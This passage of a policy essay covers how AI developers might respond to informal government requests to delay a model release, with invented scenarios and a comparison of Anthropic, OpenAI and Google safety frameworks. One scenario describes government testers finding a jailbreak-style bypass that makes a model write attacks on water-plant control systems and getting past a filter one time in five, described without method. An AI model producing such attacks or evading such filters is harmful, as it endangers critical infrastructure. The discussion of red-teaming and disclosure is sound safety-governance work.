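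A technical reviewer from outside both the company and the agency would be more convincing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has rules for outside reviewers that would work fairly well here. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. They must keep national security matters confidential but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. Anthropic wrote these rules for reviews of its own risk reports, so a reviewer of government evidence would also need a security clearance and independence from the agency making the request.

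If officials refuse both options, the developer has only their word to go on. It should still grant the three-day hold if the alleged harm is severe enough, but officials should have to issue an order for any longer delay.

### When disclosure could help attackers

If a developer announces that it is delaying a release because of a bypass, attackers learn that the bypass exists. But it can disclose the government's request at once and the technical details later. Security researchers already do this with software flaws, commonly giving the maker about 90 days to write a fix before they publish.

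A developer can issue a general warning quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI told the public in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion only the night before.

Anthropic's redaction rules let it remove material from a public risk report for reasons of national security or public safety, but it must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. A developer could likewise disclose that it has received a government request, try to give a brief reason, and set a fixed date for publishing the rest. If revealing even the existence of the request would be dangerous, the developer should immediately tell its board and an outside reviewer, so that they can remind it to publish later.

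### When the developer is small

A startup with one product can't bargain with the White House as Anthropic can. It may not have a policy team, let alone an employee with a security clearance. Developers could help by jointly publishing a standard letter that asks for the reason for the delay, its scope and its end date. A small company that sent the letter would look less defiant because other companies would be sending it too.

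Because of the antitrust risk described earlier, the letter should leave the length of any hold blank, and each company should decide independently whether to use the letter and how to answer each request.

Anthropic has invited other model providers to join its work on a severity scale for bypasses. A scale like this would help a small company describe a flaw in terms officials recognize, though the company would still need someone to test the flaw. Several developers could jointly pay an outside reviewer to do this.

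Shared terms wouldn't protect a startup from an official determined to punish it. For that it would need a law.

### Three invented requests

#### A specific flaw and a ten-day limit

On Monday CAISI writes to a developer that plans to launch a model on Wednesday. CAISI's testers have found a bypass that gets the model to write working attacks on the control systems of water plants. They attach the prompts and ask for a delay of up to ten days.

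The requester is easy to identify, and the letter already contains the reason, scope and end date. The alleged harm is severe and irreversible, so the automatic hold begins. By Tuesday night the developer's engineers have reproduced the attack, and no rival model on sale can do the same. In the example above, these two findings would put the chance that the request is well founded at 96 percent.

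The developer first makes a counteroffer to launch on Wednesday with a filter that blocks every question about industrial control systems. But CAISI's testers still get past the filter in one attempt out of five, so the decision-makers agree to wait on two conditions. The delay must end after ten days or when a better filter passes CAISI's test, whichever comes first, and the makers of the control systems must get access to the model in the meantime.

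The developer announces that CAISI has asked for a short delay over a cyber flaw, without naming water plants. The new filter passes on the seventh day, and the developer launches three days early. It publishes the details once the water plants have installed their patches.

If the filter had failed on the tenth day, the developer could reasonably have agreed to one more week, because everyone would have known what the week was for.

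#### An open-ended hold with no reason

The evening before a launch, a White House aide calls the chief executive and asks the company to hold the model "until further notice" for national security reasons. The company emails the aide a summary of the call and asks about the reason, the scope and the end date. The aide replies that the subject is too sensitive to write about but that the harm could be catastrophic.

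That is enough to justify a three-day hold. The company offers to send an employee with a clearance and asks whether CAISI or the NSA shares the concern, but gets no answer. In its own tests, the company finds no capability that customers can't already get from a rival's model.

The low probability counts against the request, but the bigger problem is that nobody can use the extra time, because engineers don't know what flaw to fix and hospitals don't know what attack to prepare for. A longer delay would prevent almost no harm, so on the fourth day the company launches with extra monitoring. It sends the aide its reasons and promises to reconsider immediately if anyone provides evidence.

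Suppose the aide instead mentions the company's export licenses. The safety judgment stays the same, but the company may decide refusing is too risky. It could then offer a delay of no more than two weeks, or ask for a formal order. It should keep a careful record of the remark, and it shouldn't tell the public that the delay is for safety reasons.

#### A delay until after an election

Three weeks before a national election, an official asks a developer to hold a new model until the day after the vote because it "might spread misinformation about the candidates."

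The end date is clear but suspicious. A model that misleads people about politics would still do so the day after the election, so the date suggests more concern about the election result than about the model. The alleged harm could be serious, but nothing suggests it is severe and irreversible enough for an automatic hold.

The developer should still test the claim. It can check whether the new model gives wrong polling dates more often than the model already on sale, and whether it treats the candidates differently. If the new model is more accurate, a delay would leave voters with the less accurate one.

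Waiting may also be the wrong remedy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, includes election interference under "harmful manipulation". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with such risks better than testing before release. This is plausible because an influence campaign depends on how many accounts someone runs and what they do with them, although it is also a convenient view for a company that wants to launch.

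The developer should therefore refuse the delay and offer to send users who ask about voting to official election websites, watch for coordinated campaigns, and apply the same rules to every candidate. It should disclose the government's request before the election, since voters can't use the information afterward.

The answer would be different if the official had evidence that the model could break into voter registration systems. The developer should then treat the request like the water plant one and delay the release until somebody has fixed the problem, whether that happens before or after the election.

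### What the developers' own policies provide

None of the leading developers appears to have published a procedure like this one. Their safety policies deal mostly with risks that the developers themselves find.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company assesses severe risks. OpenAI has a governance framework and a *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The table compares these documents with Anthropic's policy.

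| Developer | Who decides on a release | Role of governments | Procedure for a request to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic may redact reports for national security | None |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | They give feedback on risks and receive incident reports | None in the governance framework |
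| Google | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Google aims to tell authorities about serious unmitigated risks | None in the governance and disclosure sections |

Anthropic's omission is the most surprising. The latest version of its policy took effect on July 8, a week after Fable 5 returned, and none of its five changes concerns government requests. OpenAI's governance framework dates from May and Google's framework from April, both before the June restrictions.

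Anthropic promises to delay in two situations that depend on its rivals. If it clearly leads in highly capable AI, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause development in other cases whenever it considers this appropriate. It could therefore agree to almost any request without breaking its policy, whether or not officials had evidence.

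Anthropic has a rule worth copying. When the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic made much the same argument about the Fable 5 bypass. The rule applies to risk reports, but a developer could also require board approval before refusing a government request on this ground. The argument is often correct, but it is also the most convenient one for a company eager to launch.

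OpenAI's plan for safety incidents comes closest to a procedure for handling such requests. It lists a "notification from regulators" as one way OpenAI may learn of a potential incident, which staff then assess, investigate and fix. A report of a bypass would presumably go through this process, but a phone call asking OpenAI to wait might not if it didn't involve an incident.

OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could undermine that judgment. Its staff could compare an official's evidence with this written reasoning. On nuclear and radiological risks, the Preparedness Framework provides for consulting the US government and handling classified information. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so some of these details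 may have changed.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't help much when a government's request is baseless. In that case, the company needs somebody with the authority and the nerve to say no.

Google's framework doesn't name a decision-maker. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Outsiders couldn't tell from that section who would respond if an official asked Google to delay a release.

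The companies have been more forthcoming about what the law should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares two proposals from June. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one. Either company could publish how it will answer informal requests without waiting for Congress. Doing so would be easier before the next request arrives, when the terms would apply to every administration and nobody could take them as a reply to a particular official.
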